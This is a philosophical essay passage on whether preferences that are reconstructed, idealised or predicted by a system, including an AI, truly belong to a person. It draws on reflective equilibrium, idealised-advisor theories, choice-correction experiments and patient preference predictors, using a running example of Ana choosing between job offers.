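Philosophers use a method called reflective equilibrium to reconcile conflicting judgements. A person starts with judgements about particular cases, looks for principles that explain them, and revises the judgements or the principles until they fit together. Nelson Goodman described the method for logic in the 1950s, and John Rawls made it famous in moral philosophy.

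Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned this method into a formal model in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). The model has a set of sentences and a list of arguments that connect them. A person's state consists of her commitments, meaning the sentences she accepts, and a theory, meaning a small set of principles. Three measures determine how good a state is:

- *Account* measures how well the theory's implications match her current commitments.
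- *Systematicity* measures how much the theory implies relative to the number of principles it needs.
- *Faithfulness* measures how well her current commitments respect the ones she started with.

The overall score is a weighted sum of the three scores. The model starts with the initial commitments and picks the theory that fits them best, then adjusts the commitments to suit the theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Faithfulness is always measured against the initial commitments. Without this comparison, a series of small revisions could take a person far from her initial commitments.

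A simplified example shows how the weights matter. Suppose Ana starts with ten judgements about jobs, and four theories can each decide all ten cases. She revises her judgements to match whichever theory she adopts, so every theory gets a perfect score for account. Each principle after the first lowers systematicity by 0.1, and each starting judgement she gives up lowers faithfulness by 0.1.

| Principles in the theory | Starting judgements kept | Systematicity | Faithfulness |
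|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 10 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Three | 10 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Two | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One | 6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Ana can go from four principles to three without giving up any of her judgements, so anyone who values order at all should do it. After that, making the principles more systematic always makes them less faithful to her judgements. Dropping the third principle means giving up one judgement, and dropping the second means giving up three more.

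The best theory for Ana depends on how the weight is split between the two measures. If systematicity gets less than half the weight, she should use three principles and keep all ten of her judgements. If it gets between half and three quarters, she should use two principles. If it gets more than three quarters, she should use one principle and abandon four judgements.

The formula that Beisbart and colleagues use squares each shortfall, so small departures are penalised very little. With the same figures, two principles would then be best whenever systematicity gets between 25% and about 94% of the weight, so the choice of scoring formula can determine whether Ana keeps a judgement.

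Ana's ten judgements don't determine these weights. A philosopher might happily give up four judgements for one elegant principle, while someone else might feel that the same trade betrays what she cares about. Armstrong also aims for an adequate utility function and warns that searching for an elegant one could sacrifice genuine preferences. The Stanford twins show how this could happen, since their political opinions fitted together more neatly than those of the people they represented.

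### Extending a preference to new cases

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, objected to the step that extends partial preferences to every possible situation. Armstrong had written that standard machine learning should already be able to do this. Dai replied that he values positive conscious experiences but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. He argued that people extend a concept like this by doing philosophy, and that an AI could do the same only if someone understood that process well enough to teach it.

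Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning couldn't yet do this. He placed the difficulty earlier in his procedure, where the system works out what a person's concepts refer to. But some part of the system must still determine whether the person's concern for conscious experience covers a new kind of mind, and her judgements about familiar minds may not be enough to answer that.

*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* argues that data about existing cases don't determine how to extend a preference to new ones, so the additional information has to come from the model and the way its designers train it. For example, someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants to keep her organs in their present condition would make much the same choices today. If technology could replace organs with better machines, the first might gladly become a cyborg, while the second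 would refuse.

One reader replied that the system could find all the reasonable ways to extend the preference, invent cases on which they disagree, and ask the person about those cases until one interpretation stands out. This would probably work well for the cyborg question, which most people can understand. The critic doubted that it would work for choices about the distant future, because people give contradictory answers about strange cases after too little thought. Asking is harder still under Armstrong's procedure, which permits only short questions and gives unfamiliar situations less weight. Those restrictions protect people from manipulation, but they limit how much philosophical reasoning can enter the synthesis.

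Dai also worried that many people's meta-preferences seem terrible. Armstrong answered that in such cases he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. That may be wise, but someone has to judge that the meta-preferences are terrible, and the person who holds them presumably disagrees.

Dai's objection is much weaker for Ana's jobs, because predicting how she would rate a fourth job from its salary, commute and distance from home is close to ordinary curve fitting. The objection becomes serious when the new job has a feature the old ones lacked, such as work she finds morally doubtful, because no amount of data about commutes would show how much that matters to her.

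### What remains to check against

Charlie Steiner, another writer on AI alignment, thought Armstrong hadn't gone far enough in calling the result constructed. He argued that the utility function exists only in the AI's model of a person. In his view, a person is a cluster of atoms and has preferences only under a simplified description supplied by whoever is modelling her. Once designers have chosen a model of people and a procedure for learning values, the AI has no further "actual preferences" to check its answer against. Steiner thinks the real task is to model people as they want to be modelled, and he finds this conclusion liberating.

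Armstrong said this was one reason he writes about synthesising preferences rather than learning them. But he suggested saying, more mildly, that people have no *consistent* preferences and that the AI should look for a good approximation that covers their contradictions and uncertainties.

Armstrong's version fits Ana better. She made three comparisons, and a ranking that overturned all of them would misrepresent her under almost any description of her mind. A system can therefore check its ranking against her answers, but it can't check whether the ranking reconciles them correctly, because no ranking agrees with all three and she has never settled the conflict herself.

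Steiner's argument undermines one defence of a synthesis, which is that the procedure may be crude but better versions will get closer to the person's true ordering. If she has no true ordering, "closer" needs another meaning. Steiner suggests defining it by how the person wants to be modelled, which makes success depend on her meta-preferences. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* warns against relying on these too heavily, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if put into practice.

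### Values with no common scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the utility function itself because it assumes that a person's preferences are complete. Some of her values may be incommensurable, with no common scale for weighing them. Ana might not be able to weigh time with her parents against work that fascinates her, however long she thinks about it, and a complete ordering would then contain a comparison she never made.

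Tied scores don't properly represent this situation. If Ana were indifferent between the research and home-town jobs, an extra $10 a year for either should make her prefer it. If she can't compare them, $10 won't help her choose, and even $1,000 may not. Least squares gave all three jobs a score of 0 once the strengths were equal, and a system that treated this tie as indifference would choose where she lives based on a trivial bonus.

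Ana has to choose a job, but she can do so without judging it better than the others, so she doesn't need a complete ranking from the system. It can tell her which comparisons her answers support and leave the rest open. Armstrong's argument about stability applies more strongly to a powerful AI that acts on its own for years than to a system that advises someone about three jobs. Even for the powerful AI, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and that designers could build systems whose preferences are locally coherent but don't fit any utility function.

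Instead of a single score, a system could give each option a range or a separate score for each value. It could also use a partial order, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. Armstrong said he wasn't sure that partial preferences need to cover every situation before the system combines them.

For Ana, a cautious system could keep only what the defensible rankings have in common. Least squares gives the order city, home-town, research. The minimum-reversal rule allows either home-town, city, research or city, research, home-town. The three rankings agree only in putting the city job above the research job. So the system could tell her that her answers favour the city job over the research job but don't settle where the home-town job belongs. Even that comparison between the city and research jobs depends on pay. If the system cuts the comparison's strength to 1 because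 she doesn't want pay to rule her, the minimum-reversal rule also allows research, home-town, city, and the rankings no longer agree on any pair.

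## Whether approval by a better-informed self makes preferences one's own

Suppose a system gives Ana a complete ranking of her three job offers. She could reasonably ask in what sense the ranking is hers. Consistency isn't enough to make it hers, since a ranking she would reject outright can be just as consistent.

### Two tests that fail

A reconstructed preference must depend on Ana's attitudes to be hers, but this is not enough, because a distorted summary of her attitudes depends on them too. The derivation test counts a preference as Ana's if the system computed it from data about her. A program that reversed her ranking of a hundred jobs would pass, because it uses only her answers and its output would change if they did, yet it would be wrong about every pair. A recruiter's program that counted each of her remarks about pay ten times would also pass. So would the least-squares ranking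 of her three offers and both of the minimum-reversal rankings, although they disagree with one another.

Another test, the matching test, compares the result with what Ana says now, and a preference is hers if the two agree. The upside-down ranking fails this test, but so does every correction. If she ranks the city job above the research job only because she misread a salary, the corrected preference doesn't count as hers, even if she would thank the system for pointing out the mistake. No ranking of her three offers can pass either, because her answers form a circle. Requiring the system to match only most of her answers would allow some corrections, but counting matches doesn't show which answers it may drop.

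### The idealising answer

Many philosophers would let Ana decide which answers to drop, but under better conditions than her present ones. Applied to ownership, this view holds that a preference is a person's own if and only if she would endorse it with full information and sound reasoning. The upside-down ranking fails this test because she would reject it, while the corrected view of the salaries passes. The test also explains how a reconstruction could improve on Ana's own account of her preferences and still be hers.

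In *Facts and Values* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton gave an influential account of a person's good as what the person would want himself to want if he looked at his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. In another paper from the same year, Railton describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead.

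In Railton's version, the idealised self advises the actual person rather than replacing that person's wants with its own. This matters because the two are in different positions. A fully informed Ana would not want to visit the city before deciding, since she would already know what living there is like, but she would want the actual Ana to visit.

Railton was defining a person's good, which can differ from what the person prefers. But he did connect a person's good with ownership. He thought a conception of someone's good that could never engage him, even if he were rational and aware, would be "intolerably alienated".

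The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar idea a goal for AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Handing him box B goes against his request but gives him what he would have chosen if he had known. Yudkowsky extends this from one missing fact to what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He proposes that a powerful AI should work this out for humanity as a whole and act only where the extrapolated wishes agree.

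Yudkowsky named three things that could make an extrapolation less trustworthy. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is now. Fred's case has almost no distance, because a single sentence about the boxes would persuade him. Armstrong, by contrast, doesn't present his synthesis as what a person would arrive at on ideal reflection.

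The idealising answer can establish that a reconstruction belongs to Ana only if all of the following are true:

- One person could have all the relevant information and compare the options in the light of it.
- That person would still be enough like Ana to speak for her.
- Her approval would have more authority than the actual Ana's.
- Full information and sound reasoning would lead to one verdict.

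Critics have attacked each of these assumptions. Most were writing about value or welfare, but their objections apply at least as strongly to ownership.

### Knowing what each life is like

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher David Sobel doubts that a single better-informed self could hold in mind and compare all the lives it would have to judge. For each life the person might lead, that self would need something closer to experience than a description, because someone can read a great deal about parenthood or grief without learning what they are like.

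She could try the lives one after another, but she would bring her memories of the earlier ones into the later ones. Sobel's example is an Amish life. For many who live it, part of the experience is never having known the alternatives. Someone who has already sampled a dozen other lives can't experience it that way.

Perhaps she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel sees little reason to trust her judgement at that point. She would suddenly remember being many people with different tastes, each of whom may have found her own life the natural one. Having all these memories does not settle whose tastes she should use to compare the lives.

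This objection is strongest against the requirement that the better-informed self be fully informed. Ana doesn't need to live every possible life to choose between three jobs, and a week in each place might teach her most of what matters. A defender could also replace the single judge with a panel of better-informed Anas, each of whom knows one of the lives well. But the panel might disagree, and someone would then have to choose a rule for combining its verdicts, the same problem that Ana's own three answers created.

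### Whether the informed self can speak for the actual one

Even if an idealised Ana could exist, the philosopher Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that this Ana might be too different from the actual one for her approval to count as Ana's. Becoming fully informed would change Ana in other ways, because what someone notices and appreciates depends on her character. A timid person, for example, may be unable to grasp what is good about a risky life unless she becomes less timid. An Ana who could fully appreciate every option would need traits that the actual Ana lacks, and the actual Ana might ask why she should care what this other woman thinks.

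Sobel suggests that a self with vastly greater knowledge and abilities might see an ordinary life much as a healthy person sees life after a severe brain injury, and might conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

Railton's advice structure partly answers this. The idealised Ana has to say what she wants for the actual Ana, given the actual Ana's limits and tastes, and can't just report that she herself would find the home-town job boring. But this assumes that she still cares about the actual Ana on the actual Ana's terms, and knowing a lot about someone doesn't guarantee that.

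Rosati suggested in 1996 a further requirement that the actual person, when calm, awake and thinking clearly, must care about what she would want under the idealised conditions. Ana would probably care what she would think of the offers if she knew the true salaries, but she might not care what she would think after a thousand simulated lifetimes. The requirement rules out any idealisation so extreme that the actual person wouldn't care about its results, which gives much of the authority back to her.

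### Why an improved preference should count for more

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks why anyone who thinks preferences are the source of value should want to improve them first. People usually prefer to judge under good conditions because those conditions help them track something independent of their opinions. They trust a working watch over a broken one, for example, because the time doesn't depend on what either watch shows. But if Ana's preferences make things valuable for her, better preferences have nothing further to track, and replacing her actual ones looks arbitrary.

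The preferences Ana actually has are hers in the most obvious sense, so it is odd to say that the ones she would have if she were better informed are more her own. If the better-informed Ana is instead good at detecting what the actual Ana already prefers, her approval is only evidence that a preference is Ana's and doesn't make it hers.

One reply is that a preference is about its object as it really is. Fred wants the diamond, so telling him where it is helps him get what he already wants. Lonnie wants to feel better, and knowing the facts about milk helps him do that. This is a good reason to correct a person's factual mistakes, but it doesn't obviously justify making them think faster or giving them a better character, since those changes could give them new aims.

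Another reply is that many people want their better-informed selves to guide them, and that their idealised preferences have authority because of this actual preference. This works for people who have that preference, but gives an AI system no reason to idealise someone who doesn't. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation can be. He thinks subjectivism requires idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

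### Many better-informed selves

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) discusses "idealizing subjectivism", the view that a person should value what an idealised version of her would value. This had been roughly his best guess about the nature of value, but he came to doubt that it could provide a privileged standard. One reason is that a person can be idealised in many ways, which may lead to different selves, and facts about the actual person may not determine which of those selves sets the standard.

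Hearing arguments in a different order could be enough to produce a different self. Suppose Ana hasn't decided how much she owes her parents and is about to hear two arguments about the home-town job.

- The argument from debt holds that her parents gave up a great deal for her, so she owes them her company now. It adds that clever reasons for leaving are usually excuses.
- The argument from freedom holds that nobody incurs a debt by being born, so she may live where she likes. It adds that guilt about leaving is usually a product of upbringing and no evidence of a duty.

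Each argument persuades Ana only if she hears it first, because each includes a reason to distrust the other. If she starts with the argument from debt, the argument from freedom sounds like a clever excuse. If she starts with the argument from freedom, the argument from debt sounds like the guilt she has just learned to discount. Either way, she has heard both arguments and knows the same facts, but she endorses moving home only if she heard the argument from debt first.

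The order of ordinary evidence doesn't affect a sound reasoner's conclusion. If one piece of evidence triples the odds of a claim and another halves them, the odds end up 1.5 times as high in either order. A defender could object that the same should hold for the arguments Ana considers, but the calculation works only if each piece has a fixed weight. The weight Ana gives each argument depends on what she thinks about duty and guilt, which the arguments change. Anyone specifying the weight a sound reasoner would give them would already have to know the answer her reflection was supposed to produce.

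Warning Ana about the order effect might help, though she could respond by becoming undecided again or by deciding that one order was right. Asking an idealised Ana to choose between the orders is circular, because the two idealised Anas may each choose the order that produced her. A cautious system could keep only the conclusions she reaches in every order, much as Yudkowsky wanted his AI to act only on wishes that agree. Five arguments have 120 possible orders, and in Ana's case two are enough to leave the question about her parents open.

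Carlsmith holds a more modest view, that people can be mistaken about how to get what they already value and can choose how much authority to give various hypothetical selves. He thinks that at some point a person has to create herself instead of trying to discover who she would become. This raises the question of authorship, the relation a person has to a preference by forming it or committing to it.

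### Showing people their own conflicts

Researchers can test small corrections to a person's preferences, though they can't run an experiment on a fully informed person. The statistician Leonard Savage wrote in 1954 that when he reversed one of his own preferences to fit his theory, he had "corrected an error". In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck tested whether other people also see such reversals as correcting errors.

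The researchers began by asking 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow. One rule was transitivity, which says that someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C. Participants could let a rule make a choice for them or make it themselves, and the decision could affect what they were paid. To check that people weren't accepting rules indiscriminately, the researchers also offered a reversed version of each rule, such as one that would have the same person pick C over A. On average, about 85% of participants accepted each of the six original rules, and 11% accepted each reversed one.

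Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. Accepting a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Finally, participants saw each rule they had accepted beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. The researchers repeated a shorter version online with 500 people, using only the independence rule, under which people choosing between two lotteries should ignore any part the lotteries share.

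| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six sensible rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Keep the same favourite when a rejected option disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Choose the same way each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% | 8% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
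| All reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as choices that people came to see as mistakes. When participants resolved a conflict by changing only their choices or only the rule, they kept the sensible rule and changed their choices 79% of the time. They did the same for reversed rules 36% of the time, which still suggests that some people will adjust their choices to fit almost any rule they have accepted.

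The online results are more troubling, because people changed their choices to fit the reversed independence rule exactly as often as to fit the real one. Online participants may have paid less attention, and independence is a hard rule to understand. Even so, such a revision is poor evidence that the person has discovered what she really wants.

Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking weren't more likely to side with the independence rule either. Those with above-average scores changed their choices to fit the rule in 27% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 30%, compared with 36% and 17% for those with below-average scores. The result covers only one difficult rule, and Nielsen and Rehbeck treat it as only suggestive, but it doesn't support the idea that better reasoners will converge on consistency.

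Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a replication with 451 people that focused on the rule about rejected options. They confirmed that people want to follow the sensible rules, but found evidence that people see violations as mistakes only for that rule and for transitivity. The absence of the rule about choosing the same way each time is surprising given the 79% in the table, though the original study had only seven conflicts with the reversed version of that rule to compare against. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more demanding rules even when someone points them out.

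A system that silently enforced every rule its user had accepted would have done what these participants chose in just under half of the conflicts. In another 13% they chose to give up the rule, and in 37% they left things as they were, whether because they were content to or because they were too tired to change them. Nielsen and Rehbeck found some signs of fatigue. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to choose for themselves, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

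### Reconsidering retirement plans

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices between retirement investments instead of asking them to accept abstract rules. They presented the same choice in several ways. One screen might show an investment whose outcome depended on two coin tosses in a row, and another the same odds combined into one step.

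When a student answered two versions differently, the computer displayed the answers together and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. The student could change either answer, both or neither. The computer also displayed pairs of answers that already agreed, to see whether the question alone made people change their minds. Students whose choices among investments formed a circle could rank the investments or decline to.

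The main results come from 237 students who returned two to four weeks later to repeat the procedure. They made their answers agree in 46.0% of the inconsistent pairs and changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed. Between the start of the first session and the end of the second, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and circles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

One kind of inconsistency did not decline. Some students chose differently between the same two investments depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe option. The rate was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues think these students may care about what they gave up, much as Erna cares whether she is taking the last piece of fruit. A system that treated every inconsistency as an error would have overruled their choices.

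When students revised an answer, they said in 45.7% of cases that they had made a mistake, and in 38.4% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both reasons as support for the rule that the two answers should agree, and they think the second suggests that deliberating helped students understand their preferences better. But the second reason, read literally, describes a new preference. In an example from Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* (2023), Logan notices that he prefers Melville to Shakespeare and Shakespeare to Goethe, and the threat of a contradiction prompts him to prefer Melville to Goethe. He may fully endorse that preference even though he didn't hold it before.

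If reconsideration revealed settled preferences, students should have given much the same answers in both sessions. Among those who saw the same sums of money both times, agreement between the sessions was 72.5% for initial choices and 77.7% for revised ones. The improvement suggests that students corrected some real errors. But it is small compared with the fall in inconsistencies, and more than a fifth of the revised choices still differed a few weeks later. Apparently, a person can make her preferences more consistent on two occasions and approve of different results each time.

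### Persuasion and distance

What people approve of also depends on what researchers show them. Benjamin and colleagues review older experiments in which participants read arguments for and against the independence rule. In one, by Slovic and Tversky in 1974, participants found the argument against the rule more compelling. In 2017 Vincent Eli trained people to understand the rule and two rivals to it. Among those who understood all three, the largest group made choices that broke the independence rule. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that Nielsen and Rehbeck found more support for the rule because their participants saw an appealing rule without an argument for breaking it.

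Their procedure had a bias too. The screen told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" another elsewhere, and the researchers later recommended replacing "but" with "and". *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both main approaches to testing for mistakes as involving some "education" or "preaching". A system that explains Ana's conflicts to her would face the same difficulty, because it has to choose which considerations to mention and in what order.

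Benjamin and colleagues cite Railton to defend their method. They assume that as conditions get closer to ideal, people's choices get closer to those they would make in ideal conditions. They acknowledge that this may be false and that they haven't validated it. A little more information can make a decision worse. If Ana learns that the city job pays more but not that the company is about to close, she is better informed but further from the choice she would make if she knew everything.

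Both experiments tested corrections with very little of what Yudkowsky called distance. Participants saw two of their own recent answers and a short explanation of the conflict, and they were free to refuse the correction. Many accepted, especially when the rule was simple, which is fair evidence that people will endorse small corrections they can understand. It is much weaker evidence about approval at the end of a long series of revisions, where each new self approves the next and the last may want things the first would have rejected. Ana can check a corrected salary against the offer letter, but she has no comparable way to check a claim that, after centuries of reflection, she would no longer care about living near her parents.

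## Whether a prediction can stand in for a person's own decision

Suppose a system correctly predicts that Ana will accept the hometown job. Some philosophers would deny that the prediction could have replaced her decision. They think a person makes a preference her own by forming it or committing to it, and nobody else can do that for her, even with perfect knowledge of what she will do.

### Making up one's mind

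In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran describes two ways to answer a question about one's own mind: looking for evidence, as an observer would, and thinking about the matter itself. A woman asked whether she thinks it will rain normally looks at the sky rather than reviewing her past remarks about the weather. In the same way, Ana normally works out which job she wants by thinking about the jobs. She makes up her mind by answering the question, while an observer who answered it would only be describing her mind.

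People can also learn about their attitudes from evidence. A woman who is angry with a dead parent for abandoning her may discover her anger only from signs her therapist points out. She may be certain that the therapist is right and still not see the parent as having wronged her. Moran regards this as a kind of estrangement from her own attitude. A system that ranked Ana's job offers could put her in a similar position. She might have excellent reason to believe that the ranking described her, and she would still have to decide whether to take the top-ranked job.

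If Moran is right, it matters less that people observe themselves badly. The shoppers who couldn't explain their choice of stockings could still make up their own minds. The choice-blindness experiments are harder to reconcile with his view. People in the Swedish park argued for opinions that the experimenters had secretly reversed, and finding reasons for an opinion is roughly how Moran thinks a person makes up her mind. If that is enough to make an opinion hers, the experimenters chose these people's opinions for them. A defender of Moran could reply that the participants were only explaining an answer they thought they had already given, not deciding anything. This is plausible, but it suggests that a person can't always tell whether she is making a decision or explaining one she has already made.

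Harry Frankfurt held that whether a desire is a person's own depends on the person's attitude towards it. His 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* compares two addicts who both crave a drug and take it. One hates the craving, while the other is happy to act on it. Frankfurt held that the unwilling addict identifies with his desire to stop, which makes that desire more truly his own and the craving something like an outside force. If Ben feels this way about dessert, his wish to eat less sugar is his own and his nightly craving is not, however often he gives in.

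Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is just another desire, and asked why it should represent what the person really wants. Frankfurt later answered that a person can end the series of desires about desires by committing himself wholeheartedly to one of his conflicting desires. A system might correctly predict which desire Ben would commit to if he faced the question, but neither desire is his own in Frankfurt's sense until he makes that commitment.

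The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that commitment can also create reasons. She starts from cases like Ana's, in which a small raise for one job doesn't make it the better job. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman 2021) explains her argument with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie. The diner cares only about taste and has tried both, so she isn't short of information, and neither tastes better to her. Whipped cream would improve the pie but wouldn't make it taste better than the sorbet, so the two weren't equally good to begin with. Chang describes such options as "on a par", meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal.

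The diner's reasons then don't settle her choice. Chang holds that she can put her will behind one option and so give herself a new reason for it. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, applies this to someone torn between music and accountancy. If the two careers are on a par, the person has to commit to being someone who puts artistic pleasure above financial security, or the reverse. Kozlovski sees this as creating an answer rather than discovering one.

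Goodman and Kozlovski both conclude that AI cannot make these choices for people. Kozlovski grants that an algorithm could easily be written to pick an option, but thinks that people who used it would give up the power to shape who they are. This argument works only if parity is real. A sceptic could say that the diner's idea of tastiness is merely vague, or that she would find a preference if she thought for longer.

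Parity would also limit what a system can learn from choices. Goodman points out that if the diner takes the pie, an observer can't conclude that she thought it at least as good as the sorbet, because she may have thought them on a par. A fitted utility function can't represent parity and would probably show a slight preference for pie.

### A correct forecast, one day early

On Thursday evening, a system forecasts that Ana will accept the job in her home town, and for what reasons, and someone seals the forecast in an envelope. On Friday she thinks about her parents, resolves to be a person who lives near her family, and accepts. The forecast was right about her choice and her reasons, and it can't have influenced her because she never saw it.

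What the forecast described depends on Ana's state of mind on Thursday. If she had already made up her mind without telling anyone, it described her decision. If her attitudes clearly favoured going home but she hadn't yet considered them together, it was a good inference about the choice they supported. But if the jobs were on a par and she was undecided, she had no preference for the home-town job on Thursday, and the forecast described one that she would form the next day. The forecast is equally accurate in all three cases, so its accuracy can't show whether Ana had the preference when the system made the forecast.

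Suppose the system had also sent an acceptance on Thursday night. Ana would have the same job, but she wouldn't have accepted it. A forecast that Ben will promise to lend a friend his car doesn't oblige him to lend it, even if he was about to promise. A forecast that a patient will agree to an operation isn't consent. Promising and consenting are actions, and a person who is predicted to take them hasn't yet taken them.

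A sceptic could reply that promises and consent depend on social rules about what binds people, and that Ana has lost very little if she gets the job she would have chosen anyway. This is surely right for small choices. A regular customer may be delighted when the waiter brings her usual pistachio ice cream before she orders.

The job is different if Chang is right, because Ana's resolution to live near her family gave her a reason to take it, and she hadn't made that resolution on Thursday. She would arrive in her home town with the same balance of reasons as before. She might commit to the place afterwards, but she might also spend years wondering about the city.

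If Ana tells the system on Wednesday to accept whichever job it predicts she would choose on Friday, the decision is still hers because the system acts on her authority. But she then never chooses on Friday, so nobody can find out whether the prediction was right.

### Why people resist handing over large decisions

*Uncomfortable Decisions*, by the psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher L. A. Paul, starts from a joke. A behavioural economist is agonising over a job offer. Her friend reminds her that she studies decisions for a living, and tells her to list the pros and cons, weight them and add them up. She shouts at him that this is serious. Bloom and Paul think the joke works because people dislike making important decisions by impersonal procedures, such as doing a sum, tossing a coin, or deferring to a wiser friend or an AI. People happily use the same sources for information, as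 long as they make the final decision themselves.

Bloom and Paul suspect that this reluctance has little to do with reliability. Someone who hates cheese has good reason to ignore high ratings for a cheese restaurant, but almost nobody has tastes so unusual that she should prefer a hotel everyone else hated. The two other sources they suggest are autonomy, meaning control over the decision, and authenticity, which in Paul's sense requires a person to grasp what her options would be like. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* quotes Paul's ideal for life-changing decisions, which is to assess each possible future by imagining what it would be like to live in it.

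Bloom and Paul compare several ways the economist could decide. An AI could pick the job that would make her happiest and decline the other offer for her, which would be neither autonomous nor authentic. It could give her the numbers and let her do the calculation, which would be autonomous but not authentic. Or she could imagine herself in each job and choose, which would be both autonomous and authentic if she can really imagine them.

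Bloom and Paul both think that people want control and are happier when they decide for themselves. They disagree about authenticity. Bloom expects that people would be content with the AI's numbers if they made the final choice. Paul doubts it, because a career can change what someone cares about. An AI might score a person's life as a dentist at +4 for happiness and her life as a pianist at +2, but in either career she would be glad she hadn't ended up in the other. An AI that chose dentistry might replace her present preferences instead of satisfying them. Bloom answers that people come to like whatever they choose, even when choosing between two identical cookies, so this effect doesn't show that large decisions need a special procedure.

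The chapter is an essay that ends with a call for experiments. Kerem Oktar and Tania Lombrozo report five in *Deciding to be authentic*, the first with 654 participants. They found that people recommend intuition for some kinds of decision and deliberation for others, and that they favour intuition where authenticity matters. This supports Paul's belief that people care about authenticity, but a gut feeling is rather different from the careful imagining she describes. In *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* (2024), Paul and two colleagues give evidence that people care what an option would be like to live through, but warn that people are unlikely to weigh this heavily when they can't know it.

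A full reconstruction of a person's preferences should include their preferences about how decisions get made. If the person wants to decide for themselves, a system therefore has a reason to respect that, although the wish doesn't prove that a forecast of their choice lacks authority.

A system could also use its model of a person to inform her decision. *Digital Life Models and Transformative Choices* (Register, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) proposes simulating how someone's life and values might develop after a choice such as having a child. The system would simulate perhaps hundreds of possible lives and describe some of them in the voice of her future self. Nobody has built such a model. Register and colleagues concede that simulated testimony isn't experience, but think it could make a decision more authentic than unaided imagination would. They also recognize that a future self's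 approval isn't enough. A person who joins a cult may come to endorse it enthusiastically, but that endorsement gives her present self no reason to join.

### Deciding for patients who cannot

A patient in a coma can't decide about her own treatment, so someone else has to. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite studies in which between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults lacked the capacity to decide when key decisions came up.

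Medical ethics has a widely accepted order of guidance for when a patient can't decide for herself. Doctors and families should first follow any wishes she expressed in advance, ideally in a written advance directive. Without such wishes, they should use substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. If nobody knows enough about her for that, they should act in her best interests. Many people never write a directive, and those who do often leave one too vague for the decision at hand, so families frequently have to rely on substituted judgement.

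*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stops at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

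Relatives who decide for a patient are called surrogates, and researchers test them by asking patients and surrogates the same hypothetical questions. The best-known summary of this research is a 2006 systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler. Funer and Hempeler report review evidence that surrogates misjudge the patient's preference in about a third of cases. Earp and colleagues cite the 2006 review and other studies to claim that surrogates barely outperform chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. Both claims could be true, because easy cases would raise the average accuracy. But the unclear cases are the ones in which doctors most need to know what the patient wanted.

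In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey a large number of people about their treatment preferences in hypothetical situations, and record characteristics such as age, sex, education and religion. A statistical model would then use an incapacitated patient's characteristics to estimate what that patient would probably want. Rid and Wendler considered three roles for the prediction. It could inform the discussion between doctors and family, set a default that the surrogate could reject, or set a stronger default that would stand unless someone had a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

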